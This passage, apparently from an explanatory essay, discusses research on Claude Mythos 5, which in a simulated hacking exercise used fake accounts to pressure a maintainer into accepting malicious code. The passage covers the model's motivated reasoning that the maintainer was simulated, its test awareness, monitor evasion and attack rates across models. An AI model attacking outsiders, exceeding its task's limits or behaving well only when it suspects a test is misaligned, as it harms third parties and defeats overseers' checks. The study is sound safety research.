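When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. It noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that because the exercise must have a solution and the other routes were blocked, the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models used such arguments less often, so a lack of ability does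 not explain them.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion let the task continue. They had no access to Anthropic's training data and describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

### Understanding people without acting on it

Christiano's argument assumes that even a vague understanding of people is enough to rule out the worst actions. Mythos 5 had more than a vague understanding of this situation. Given the clarifications, it correctly told the researchers that a particular stranger would be harmed and that nobody had authorised the attack, but it still attacked.

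Mythos 5's answers were already right, so a better model of people would not have helped much here. The failure was in assuming that the system chooses its actions because it predicts people would want them. Christiano's Arthur is built to work that way, but training Mythos 5 to give good answers and complete difficult tasks did not link its actions to its judgement in the same way.

Developers could try to build the link by having a separate copy of the model judge each planned action. Such a judge would probably have blocked this attack if it had been given enough clarifications. It might not have blocked it in the original run, which lacked them, because Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated when it had no clarifications. The judge would also need to take no part in the task itself. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of its work, its answers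 described the maintainer as simulated more and more often, even though its summary contained all 16 clarifications.

Bad reasoning also makes correction harder. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a different incident in which, according to Anthropic's analysis, an automated monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's written reasoning made its actions seem legitimate. Monitors may soon have less reasoning to read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

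The attack looks most like the wrong-goal error described earlier. Mythos 5 pursued the protected data skilfully and came up with reasons to disregard the limits of the exercise, but it showed no sign of aiming to hurt the maintainer. Still, Christiano expected that failures of prediction would not look malignant, and using fake accounts to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code looks fairly malignant to that stranger.

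### Better results from models that suspect a test

Later Claude models have done much better. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model might attack an outsider, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
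| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of the low figures are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as a step they couldn't complete. A more capable model with the same attitude might succeed. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for its long reasoning in about three-quarters of its runs, so it may have stopped before reaching the point of attacking. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly gave better reasons, namely that the attack was outside the task or would do harm.

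Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement.

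An earlier warning came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour but had realised when it was being tested, as the speaker recalls in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on cases resembling the blackmail tests. Such training could teach a model to recognise tests as well as to behave well in them.

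Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5, which attacked in 60% of runs, but never attacked when it recognised a test. It would have to recognise about 99.5% of the tests to bring its attack rate down to the measured 0.3%. If it recognised only 90%, it would still attack in 6% of runs. Test awareness can account for the whole improvement only if the model recognises nearly every test, including those where it doesn't mention the suspicion in its written reasoning. That is possible, but some real improvement seems more likely.

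Models may also suspect that their surroundings are fake, which can skew the results the other way. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it otherwise would, so Astra's 32% could be too high. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and models also form this belief outside tests. OpenAI has reported signs of it in 0.76% of the real work its staff gave to a later model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.
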